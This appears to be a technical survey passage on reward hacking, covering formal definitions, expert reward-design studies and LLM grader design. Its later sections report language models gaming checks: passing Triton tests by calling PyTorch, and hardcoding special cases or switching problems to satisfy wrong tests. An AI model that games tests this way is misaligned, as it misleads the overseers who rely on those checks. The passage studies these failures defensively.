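Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when such failures are possible. They compare the true reward, which represents what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward that training maximises. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

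J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains a pair, π′ and π, for which switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Suppose the set contains three policies:

| Policy | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
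| C | 1 | 8 |

Going from A to B raises both the proxy score and the true score. Going from B to C raises the proxy score from 6 to 8 but lowers the true score from 5 to 1, so the rewards are hackable. If the learner could never reach C, the same two rewards would be unhackable.

The designer might try to repair the proxy by lowering C's score to 3. Now A and C tie, B has the highest score, and the two rewards don't rank any pair of these policies in opposite orders. But a policy can also choose at random, following B in 10% of episodes and C in the rest. Its true score is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, and its proxy score is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3. Compared with A, it has a higher proxy score and a lower true one, so the rewards are hackable again.

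To close this gap, the proxy would have to give A exactly 3.75. Each proxy score would then equal 2.25 + 0.75 × the true score, so the two rewards would rank every mixture in the same order.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues extends this result to ordinary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. It applies when the environment has finitely many states and actions, every state is reachable, and the rewards are Markov. The set of policies must also contain an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. Under these conditions, any two rewards that are unhackable on the set rank all its policies identically, unless one reward gives every policy the same score.

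The theorem still applies to the set of policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy and to the set of almost deterministic policies, because both contain open sets. It doesn't apply to a finite set of policies. For any true reward on such a set, there is a proxy that is simpler in some respect and still safe.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three equally valuable rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In this example, a proxy can safely omit rooms only if together they are worth no more than any single room it still rewards.

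Few reward programs will rank every possible policy exactly as their designer would, so nearly all are hackable in this sense, and the definition by itself is a poor warning sign. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and point out that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The definition also counts pairs of policies that training is unlikely to reach. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy score and a high true one, but failing to find that policy in training is not a practical concern.

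### Stronger learners and stronger reward writers

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how often reward hacking happens in practice. Skalse and colleagues report that the three wrote flawed rewards by hand for several environments, and that training on these rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some runs, the true and proxy scores both rose at first, then the true score collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. A learner that moved from A to B to C would produce the same curves.

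Learners often stop at a policy well below the best one, so a flaw in the reward may stay hidden until optimisation improves. Skalse and colleagues describe a case from 2021 in which better optimisation taught a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah to cartwheel. The cartwheeling exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A reward that seemed safe with one learner may need rechecking with a better one.

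Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest why reward hacking would get worse with capability. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score, and a stronger optimiser is better at finding the ones that take little effort. They present this as a hypothesis, and most of their evidence concerns language models.

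Using a stronger model to write rewards can't correct a search that selects by a faulty measure. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, yet none of the systems consistently combined success with natural movement on the humanoid and patient-care tasks. The paper didn't compare Opus 5 with weaker models, so its rewards may still have been better than earlier ones.

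### How experts overfit their rewards

A reward that is correct for one learner can also be useless for another. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues examined how people usually write rewards. Their survey of 24 expert practitioners is the source of the 92% figure for trial and error cited in *Eureka*. They then tested how this practice affects the rewards.

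They used Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Practitioners later tested the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in the same world. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1. The success measure counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

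Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions with a standard algorithm called Q-learning, then changed one setting and trained them again. They also tested 107 functions written by experts with four different algorithms. For each pair of settings, they compared the two rankings of the reward functions by a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated:

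| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, six pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Knowing which reward worked best in one setting gave almost no information about which would work best in another. One expert's reward function gave an average score of 232,055 over a whole training run with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. The gap narrowed but remained large in a repeat with 30 runs of each.

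The discount factor results probably exaggerate the problem, because changing the discount factor also changes which policy is best. At 0.5, a meal nine steps away is worth only 0.2% of a meal now, so an agent may have good reason not to fetch it. Changing the learning rate does not change the best policy, yet the correlation there was just as low.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, one hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They tried about four reward functions each, and 97% added reward for partial progress, although every available algorithm could learn from the success measure alone.

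Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good, and assigned these states rewards of 1, −1 and 0.3 respectively. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

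This happens because drinking earns 0.3 at every step, while food can be nine steps away in the grid this participant used. The agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching food that far away before it becomes thirsty again. Once thirsty, it has to walk back and loses 1 per step. The cube program has the same flaw, because a good state earns reward again at every step. In the study, 83% of participants ranked states by how good they were, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

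The figure for overfitting is less certain. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangement, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes, or only four extra fed steps per 200-step episode. With several discarded rewards and three algorithms, each participant also had many chances to count as overfitting. Some cases were extreme, though, such as the participant who dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

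The study covers only one small world, and its experts had only an hour. Still, the results support Knox and colleagues' concern about tuning rewards with one algorithm, and that concern also applies to automatic searches. Before relying on the winning reward, a designer should train on it again with a different learning rate or algorithm.

### Signs after training

The clearest sign of hacking is a reward that keeps rising while a measure that training doesn't use gets worse. For the cubes, the reward might rise while the share of finished stacks falls. The measure can also fall for other reasons, such as unstable learning, so the designer should check whether the reward rose over the same period. In Wu and colleagues' cabinet experiments, the success rate fell nearly to zero by the end of training in some schedules, but this alone doesn't show that the policy was exploiting its reward.

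On many tasks, policies that earn a higher reward also behave better. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests 30 changes to reward-writing systems on nine robot tasks and finds that only four clearly help. One of the four is to evaluate the saved policy that earned the most from its own reward, instead of the last one saved. This change would probably have made the results worse if reward hacking had been common on those tasks.

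Another sign is that one component supplies nearly all of the reward. The designer should look at how much a component changes between good and bad rollouts, since a large but constant component has little influence on which behaviour is best as long as episodes last equally long. DrEureka's program for balancing on a ball contains the term

2 × exp(−distance / 5),

averaged over the feet, where distance is measured in metres from each foot to the top of the ball. With the feet 10 centimetres away it is worth about 1.96, and with the feet half a metre away it is still worth 1.81. The term looks important in a table of totals but gives little guidance about where to put the feet. Another term gives about 1.5 whenever the body is high enough and nothing when it isn't, so it probably does more to keep the robot on the ball. The policy did work, staying on a real ball for 15 seconds on average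 in the laboratory, where a person supported the robot with a strap.

Behaviour can also change abruptly during training, as when Half-Cheetah learned to cartwheel. Such a change may or may not be a real discovery, so when the reward jumps, it is worth watching rollouts from just before and just after. The designer therefore has to save policies throughout training, not only at the end.

### Measures and environments kept out of the search

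A measure can reveal these problems only if nobody has used it to train the policy or choose the reward. In one of the patient-care tasks, a robot arm scratches an itch on a person's arm. A policy trained on a generated reward earned at least 75% of the benchmark's main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward representing human preferences.

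Somebody had to think of that second reward beforehand. For the cubes, a designer might record how far the green cube moves and how hard the gripper squeezes, but leave both out of the reward and the success measure. Once the designer uses such a measure to choose between programs, it becomes part of the objective, and the designer needs a new measure for the next round.

Human ratings can serve as a held-out measure for some tasks. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the correlation between people's ratings of task completion and the benchmark's scores was 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks, but 0.36 for patient care and 0.26 for the humanoid. A low correlation doesn't show whether the ratings or the benchmark is wrong. People watching a video can't see contact force, and the humanoid's benchmark reward was faulty. The two raters agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about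 completion (0.83). Muslimani and colleagues warn that their alignment score can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what people believe.

Models that judge videos need checking too. During the study, a vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers rendered these clips again after people looked at them and noticed the problem.

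Some environments can also be kept out of the search and used to test the reward it produces. In Booth and colleagues' study, 83% of the submitted rewards worked with the food and water close together, but only 47% worked with them at opposite corners. Testing only the easy layout would have missed many of the faults.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design*, a 2021 paper on automated driving, describes a method that selects the test environments most useful for correcting a reward. It reports that this method beat both random selection and selection by difficulty. One useful environment was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, which looked easy but made the car crash. The designers in these tests were simulated from a known true reward, so the results don't show how well real people would use the method.

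### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually tests a reward in a few situations and stops when the behaviour looks right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the agent should take this into account. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as a complete statement of it. With Bayes' rule, this becomes

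P(w | r, M) ∝ P(r | w, M) × P(w),

where w is a possible true objective, r is the written reward and M is the environment in which the designer tested it. P(w) is how plausible the objective was beforehand. In the usual version, P(r | w, M) is proportional to

exp(β × the score under w of a policy trained on r in M),

so a designer with objective w is more likely to write rewards that work well by that objective in the test environment. A larger β represents a more careful designer.

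Suppose the green cube was bolted to the table during testing. No policy could move it, so a designer who cares about moving it could have written the same reward as one who doesn't. The reward therefore provides no evidence about which objective the designer has, and if the two were equally plausible before, each still has a probability of 50%.

Now the arm works at a table where the green cube is loose. Shoving it aside scores 10 if the designer doesn't mind and −10 if they do, while going around it scores 9 either way. An agent that maximised the written reward would shove the cube, but a cautious agent goes around it, because shoving could score 19 points lower and at most 1 point higher.

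Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approximate methods can reduce side effects and reward hacking in new environments. Booth and colleagues found that many experts wrote rewards that worked only in some layouts, which supports the assumption behind these methods. However, the agent can be cautious about moving the green cube only if someone has included "don't move the green cube" among the objectives it considers, because the calculation can't add new ones.

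The method also needs adapting when a language model writes the reward, because the formula assumes that the author tested the reward against their own intention. A search such as Eureka's selects rewards by a success measure, so this measure and the original instruction are probably better evidence of what the person wanted than the winning code is.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), based on a "base policy" that already behaves acceptably. A proxy is correlated if it tends to rise and fall with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits, however much the two differ elsewhere.

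One of their examples is traffic. Under typical human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a correlated proxy for commute time. But a policy trained to maximise average speed did worse on the true reward than human drivers do. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, a correlated proxy is hackable if

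J(π*) < J(π_base),

where J is the true return and π* is the best policy under the proxy. With A as the base policy in the earlier example, the proxy's best policy is C, whose true score of 1 is below A's score of 2. If C had a true score of 3, this definition would no longer count it as hacking, although B would still be better. Skalse and colleagues' definition would still count it.

The natural remedy is to penalise departure from the base policy:

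maximise proxy score − λ × distance from the base policy.

Suppose policies A, B and C are at distances 0, 1 and 4 from A. With λ = 1, their penalised scores are 3, 5 and 4, so B wins. With λ = 0.5, C wins, as it does without a penalty, and with λ = 4, A wins. Any λ between about 0.67 and 3 selects B, the best policy, but a designer who doesn't know the true scores can't calculate that range.

Wang, Tian and colleagues describe how training language models from human feedback commonly includes a penalty of this kind, because the model already writes acceptable text before this training starts. The penalty is less useful for a robot that learns from scratch, because an arm that has never stacked a cube has no good policy to stay close to. If the designer has a policy that already stacks but is slow, the penalty could help the policy get faster without learning to throw the cube.

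### Rewriting the right part

Once the designer knows where the error is, rewriting is often the simplest remedy. A missing requirement should be added to the goal statement, and usually to the success measure too. A mistranslation requires a code change and a test that would have caught it. A missing variable requires a new sensor reading or a different task. If the success measure is wrong, the designer has to correct it and repeat the selection, because one of the rejected programs may be better.

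DrEureka's safety instruction is good evidence that rewriting the goal statement can work. Repeated rewriting in the same loop is less promising. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, gains shrank with additional rounds, and the researchers suggest this is because most later revisions only adjust the weights. Adjusting weights can't add a requirement missing from both the statement and the measure.

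A rewrite also doesn't need to look more like an expert's reward. The same researchers used the EPIC distance to compare each round's best program with the benchmark's own reward on ten robot-arm tasks. Between the first and last rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in ten. Overall, the distance had almost no correlation with success (−0.08). A designer should therefore judge a rewrite by how the policy trained on it behaves.

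*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves a stronger guarantee for its own repair method, that the best policy under the repaired reward does at least as well as the base policy on the true reward. This prevents reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but the resulting policy could still be far worse than the best possible one.

### Whether reviewers find errors in readable code

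People often prefer reward programs to learned reward models because anyone can read the code. Many of the faulty programs in earlier sections support this reason, because a reader can find their faults without a training run.

But the researchers who published those programs presumably could see the code too. DrEureka's cube-turning reward appears in the same appendix as the statement that the policy isn't rewarded for faster rotation. The researchers may have noticed some of these faults and left them because the policies worked, so the examples don't show how often reviewers miss an error.

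Booth and colleagues' study is the best evidence that readability isn't enough to catch a misspecified reward. The reward had only four numbers, which is about as readable as a reward can be, yet more than half of the experts submitted one that failed in some layouts. They were working under time pressure, and a second person might have done better. But the usual mistake was to judge each state separately, and a reviewer reading a program line by line could easily do the same.

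Reviewers also need to know the discount factor and when episodes end, because the reward code alone doesn't determine whether an agent should finish the task or stay in a good state. Publications often omit such details, as Knox and colleagues found with the driving papers.

A direct test would give reviewers reward programs with planted faults and count how many they find, with and without watching rollouts. No such test seems to have been published. Until then, it is safer to assume that readable code helps mainly after a fault has appeared in the agent's behaviour. Someone who has watched the arm hold the cube forever can find the responsible line in a minute, but may have read past it several times before.

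## Writing reward programs that train language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve maths problems, write code and answer medical questions, and each of these goals needs a reward. The state is the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. An action adds the next piece of text, and a rollout is one complete answer. The reward program is a grader that takes the prompt and the finished answer, often with a reference answer, and returns a number.

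The simplest grader is an answer check, which compares the model's final number with a known one. For code, the grader is usually a test suite that runs the program on sample inputs. For open-ended questions, it can be a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Another language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and code adds up the weights of the criteria it meets.

The cube program received exact positions from the simulator, but a grader first has to find the part of an answer it needs to check. If it makes a mistake in finding that part, a correct answer can receive no reward.

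The studies in this section all train with a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a variant of it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. In the standard version, each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Adding 5 points to every answer's reward therefore has no effect, but a small bonus that only some answers earn can have a large one.

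### From an instruction to a grader

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds or writes a grader for each kind of task in a mixed training set. Its library starts with one general-purpose learned reward model. When a new question arrives, a language model (GPT-5 by default) decides whether a grader in the library can score the answers. If none can, the system finds or writes one and adds it to the library.

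For tasks with checkable answers, the model lists up to five scoring methods, such as exact match or a standard translation metric, and writes the best one as a Python function. For tasks such as conversation, it searches a public repository for a suitable reward model, downloads it and writes the code to run it. The system then checks the new tool, adds a short description and stores it in the library for later questions.

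Suppose the prompt is "A theatre sells 12 tickets at 6 dollars each. How much does it take? Put the final number after four hash marks." The reference answer is 72. A grader for this might be:

```python
import re

def compute_answer_match(prompt, response, reference):
    found = re.findall(r"####\s*(-?[\d,]*\.?\d+)", response)
    if len(found) != 1:          # no marked answer, or several
        return 0.0
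    return float(float(found[0].replace(",", "")) == float(reference))
```

It gives these rewards:

| End of the answer | Reward | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| `#### 72` | 1 | Correct |
| `#### 27` | 0 | Wrong number |
| `The total is 72.` | 0 | Right number, but ignores the instruction about format |
| `#### $72` | 0 | Right, but the function doesn't expect a dollar sign |

The last row is a grader error. Feng and colleagues' execution check wouldn't catch it, because it calls the function on one made-up example and confirms only that it returns a number without crashing. Of the 118 scripts the system wrote, 112 (94.9%) passed this check. A better check would run each script on a few answers that a person has graded, including correct ones in unusual formats.

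One of Feng and colleagues' maths datasets, GSM8K, required answers marked with hash marks, and another required them in a box. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a single learned reward model, the policy used the box everywhere, so it scored zero on GSM8K. The same thing happened with all three learned reward models of this type that they tried.

| Reward used in training | Average score, Llama-3.1-8B | Average score, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B |
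|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 | 29.1 | 32.0% |
| One learned reward model (Skywork-Llama) | 23.5 | 29.3 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 scores every answer | 39.9 | 45.9 | 92.0% |
| Rewards chosen by people for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 | 95.3% |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 | 93.7% |

The zero doesn't mean that the model forgot arithmetic, and some of the rise from 32% to 94% probably also comes from better formatting. On GSM8K, the answer check that people chose did slightly better than RLAR. RLAR's average is less than two points higher than direct scoring by GPT-5, and GPT-5 also judged the conversation answers and part of the translation tests. The saving in computation is clearer, since a training run used 23.7 million GPT-5 tokens instead of about 120 million.

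The contribution of the generated code is less clear. Feng and colleagues report that 96.4% of scoring calls went to learned reward models, yet scores on maths and coding fell significantly when they stopped the system from writing code. About half of the training questions they list are maths or coding, so one would expect code to handle far more than 4% of the calls. RLAR is good evidence that a system can match graders to tasks automatically, but weaker evidence that generated code can replace learned reward models.

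### A grader that never reads the answer

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used a search like Eureka's to look for graders. They asked the language model Kimi K2 for ten reward programs in each of five rounds. They used each program to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on GSM8K for 500 steps, then ranked the programs by the trained model's score and included the ranking in the next round's prompt. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

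The winning program counts the lines in the model's reasoning. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two lines and 1 for one line, and subtracts a point if the reasoning section is missing. It doesn't check the answer, so by itself it would give 3 points to a wrong answer with three lines of reasoning and only 1 to a right answer with one line.

However, Ahmadi and colleagues never used it by itself. Every training run also included three fixed rewards. Two of them pay up to 5 points together for the correct format. The third pays 3 points for an exactly right answer and takes away 1.5 for a wrong one, but gives 0.9 if the number is within 10% of the right one. For correctly formatted answers, the totals are:

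| Answer | Line counter | Fixed rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, three lines | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Right, one line | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong by less than 10%, three lines | 3 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Wrong by a lot, three lines | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Wrong by a lot, one line | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

A right answer therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, but a near miss with three lines scores within 0.1 of a right answer with one line.

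The line counter has the most influence when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. Suppose the model writes four badly wrong answers to a hard question, two with three lines and two with one. With the fixed rewards alone, all four receive 3.5 and the model learns nothing. With the line counter, the longer answers receive 6.5 and the shorter ones 4.5, so their advantages are 1 and −1. The model learns to write more steps, which may help it get such questions right later, but it would also learn to write more lines if the extra ones were nonsense.

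To check whether the model was simply padding its answers, Ahmadi and colleagues examined the trained model's reasoning. Correct answers averaged 6.47 lines and incorrect ones 5.51, and a larger share of the lines in correct answers contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). They conclude that the model wasn't simply padding. That is probably right, but comparing it with a model trained without the line counter would be a better test, since it would show how many lines the counter had added and what they contained.

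### What the scores show

The line counter led to an F1 score of 0.787. A program that checks both the arithmetic steps and the final answer came fourth with 0.779. The score was 0.609 with only the three fixed rewards.

Ahmadi and colleagues chose F1 to balance correct answers against correct formatting, but as they define it, it contains no more information than accuracy. Every question that the model doesn't get right counts as one error, either a wrong answer or a missing one. If a is the share of questions it gets right, this gives

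F1 = 2a / (1 + a).

The two scores therefore correspond to accuracies of 64.9% and 63.8%. The difference is about 14 questions out of 1,319.

The 0.008 gap in F1 could easily be chance. When the researchers trained their best combination of rewards with three random seeds, its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.013, and they trained each program in the search with only one seed. They also ranked the programs on the test questions, so the winner's score is probably slightly too high. The result gives no reason to think that counting lines is better than checking answers, especially since the fixed rewards checked the answer in both cases.

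The gap between 0.609 and 0.787 is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from formatting, because the test counts an answer only if the model puts it between the right markers. When the researchers also accepted numbers outside the markers, accuracy for a combination of three discovered rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%. They don't report the same comparison for the fixed rewards alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better mathematics.

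The search produced modest progress. The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round, slightly worse than with no added program, to 0.632 in the last. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that selection matters because five programs drawn at random gave an F1 of only 0.047. But one of those five was among the worst in the pool and had scored 0.059 without the other four. This single draw shows that one bad reward can ruin a combination, but it doesn't show how well random combinations usually do.

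The worst programs are instructive because all three have sensible aims:

| What the program rewarded | What the trained model did | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning | Wrote almost no reasoning and guessed | 3.0% |
| Reasoning that doesn't contain the correct answer, to discourage copying | Avoided the correct number and then guessed | 5.5% |
| Reasoning between 100 and 400 characters long | Cut its working short | 9.4% |

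Ahmadi and colleagues blame harsh penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. This explanation fits the second and third programs but not the first, which gave its bonus only for correct answers. Reading the second program should have been enough to reject it, because a student who works out a problem properly normally writes down the answer.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

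Test suites run the code, which seems safer than counting its lines, but they check only its output, and sometimes the goal is about how the code produces that output. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write fast routines for graphics processors in a language called Triton. In each task, the model is given a working version that uses PyTorch, a standard library, and has to write a new version in Triton. The tests run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

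A model can pass these tests by writing a trivial piece of Triton code and using PyTorch for the main computation. The output is correct, but the model hasn't produced a useful new routine. In terms of the four questions in the previous section, the goal statement is clear and the code contains the evidence, but the tests don't check the code.

Woo and colleagues added a check for this. Fixed rules look for actual use of the Triton code and for calls to PyTorch that do its job, and a large language model judges whether the code does what the task asks. The reward for correctness is

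reward = valid syntax × does the work in Triton × correct on five random inputs,

where each factor is 0 or 1, so failing any part earns nothing. The table shows how the new check changed the scores, as the share of tasks on which a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts:

| Model | Single operations, tests only | Single operations, with the check | Combined operations, tests only | Combined operations, with the check |
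|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

Judged by the tests alone, AutoTriton, an earlier model trained with rewards based on correctness, had almost mastered the combined operations, but in nearly every case it had not done the task. The first row shows that an ordinary model takes the shortcut even without such training. Training with a reward that accepts the shortcut does not discourage it.

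Woo and colleagues say that removing the check changes their model's score by at most 3 points, and take this as a sign that the model doesn't rely on shortcuts. But this is true only for single operations. On combined operations, removing the check raises the score from 23% to 77%. The model trained only on single operations, so it had less practice on tasks where doing the real work is hard. The check also supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so any code that fools it would count as genuine in both.

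The model's answers had a plan followed by code, and the researchers also rewarded the two parts separately, the plan for speed and the code for correctness. Correct code then earned its reward even if the plan was slow. Robot movements usually can't be divided this way. With separate rewards, the model solved 78% of the single-operation tasks, compared with 65% to 75% when the whole answer received one reward, depending on how much of that reward was for speed.

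### How many grader errors training can tolerate

If faulty graders can cause such failures, one might expect a more accurate grader always to train a better model. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that this often isn't so. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using rubrics. For the medical questions, the reward was

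reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care and 3 for asking about other medicines, and subtracts 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that advises urgent care but also recommends the unsafe dose earns (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125. If the judge misses the unsafe dose, the reward rises to 0.625.

Plesner and colleagues measured how often each of 12 language-model judges agreed with three expensive ones, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The same three then scored the trained models. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all the tests, training with Gemma produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best available judge. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing these results, so it might do worse on a new task.

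Judges that agreed more with the expensive judges didn't always train better models. On the full medical test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed more with the expensive judges. Training with LFM2 24B, which had the lowest agreement of the judges discussed (an F1 of 0.54), left the smallest model well below its untrained score. The 8-billion-parameter model also got worse when it judged its own answers, even though its agreement was about 0.76. Gemma had the same level of agreement on the harder medical questions and was one of the best judges for training.

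GRPO may explain part of this, because it uses only the differences in reward within a group of answers. If a judge wrongly gives every answer credit for asking about other medicines, that criterion has no effect on training, but nothing bad is rewarded. A judge that gives credit only to long answers would teach the model to write more. Both judges could agree with the expensive judges equally often. Plesner and colleagues note that their measure of agreement doesn't capture these relative differences, and they did not study which errors affect learning.

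Their experiments therefore cover the mistakes that ordinary language-model judges make on rubrics, measured against stronger judges that may share some of the same biases. They didn't test whether models learned to exploit a judge, and they didn't run controlled repeats with different random seeds. They also cite their earlier coding experiment, in which they flipped test results at random. With up to 20% of results flipped, the trained model stayed within about one point of a model trained on correct results.

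Random grading errors and loopholes affect training very differently. If a grader flips 20% of its verdicts at random, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favors right answers. Now suppose a model's honest attempts at a task succeed 20% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. If the model takes the shortcut in 1% of its answers, the grader's error rate is only 1%. But the shortcut earns 1 and honest attempts earn 0.2 on average, so training makes the shortcut more common, and the grader's error rate rises with it.

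A low error rate measured before training therefore does little to prevent reward hacking. A designer should measure errors again on the trained model's answers, especially those with the highest rewards. The finding about tolerance gives no reassurance about a test suite like AutoTriton's, which passes the same kind of wrong answer every time.

### Whether the habit spreads

A model that learns to satisfy a grader may carry the habit into situations where it does harm. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that write a program, see the result of one failed test and try again. The reward was the share of hidden tests the program passed. The hidden tests were correct, and the models could see only a separate set of public tests.

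After training, the researchers corrupted some of the public tests by swapping the expected outputs of two of them. A correct program now fails both, and the best response is to leave it alone. They then counted the turns in which a model changed its program to suit a wrong test:

| Model | Before training | After training | After training that included wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
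| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

Training never rewarded the models for satisfying a wrong test. They seem to have learned that following feedback usually works, and they kept following it when it was false. Better programming skill probably can't explain the nearly fourfold rise. A model that writes more correct programs has more of them to spoil, but the trained Qwen3 model succeeded on the original problems only about a fifth more often than the untrained one.

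Sometimes the models wrote the wrong answer directly into the program as a special case. Except for the Qwen3 model after ordinary training, they more often treated their first reading of the problem as a mistake and began solving a different one. This is harder for a reviewer to notice because the new program looks like an honest attempt. The 2025 commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got worse on the corrupted problems as they revised their programs.

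The remedy was to include wrong tests in training while still rewarding programs by the correct hidden tests. With this training, the Qwen3 model's success rate on the corrupted problems rose by 2.8 points over eight revisions, to 50.5%, whereas without it the rate fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. The trained model did slightly worse on a separate set of new coding problems, perhaps because it had become too likely to reject correct feedback. GPT-5 classified the behaviours, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of the 50 cases they had sorted by hand.

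These experiments cover only coding, and complying with a false test is mild misconduct compared with deception or sabotage. But MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. If so, a loophole in a coding grader can affect more than the quality of the code.
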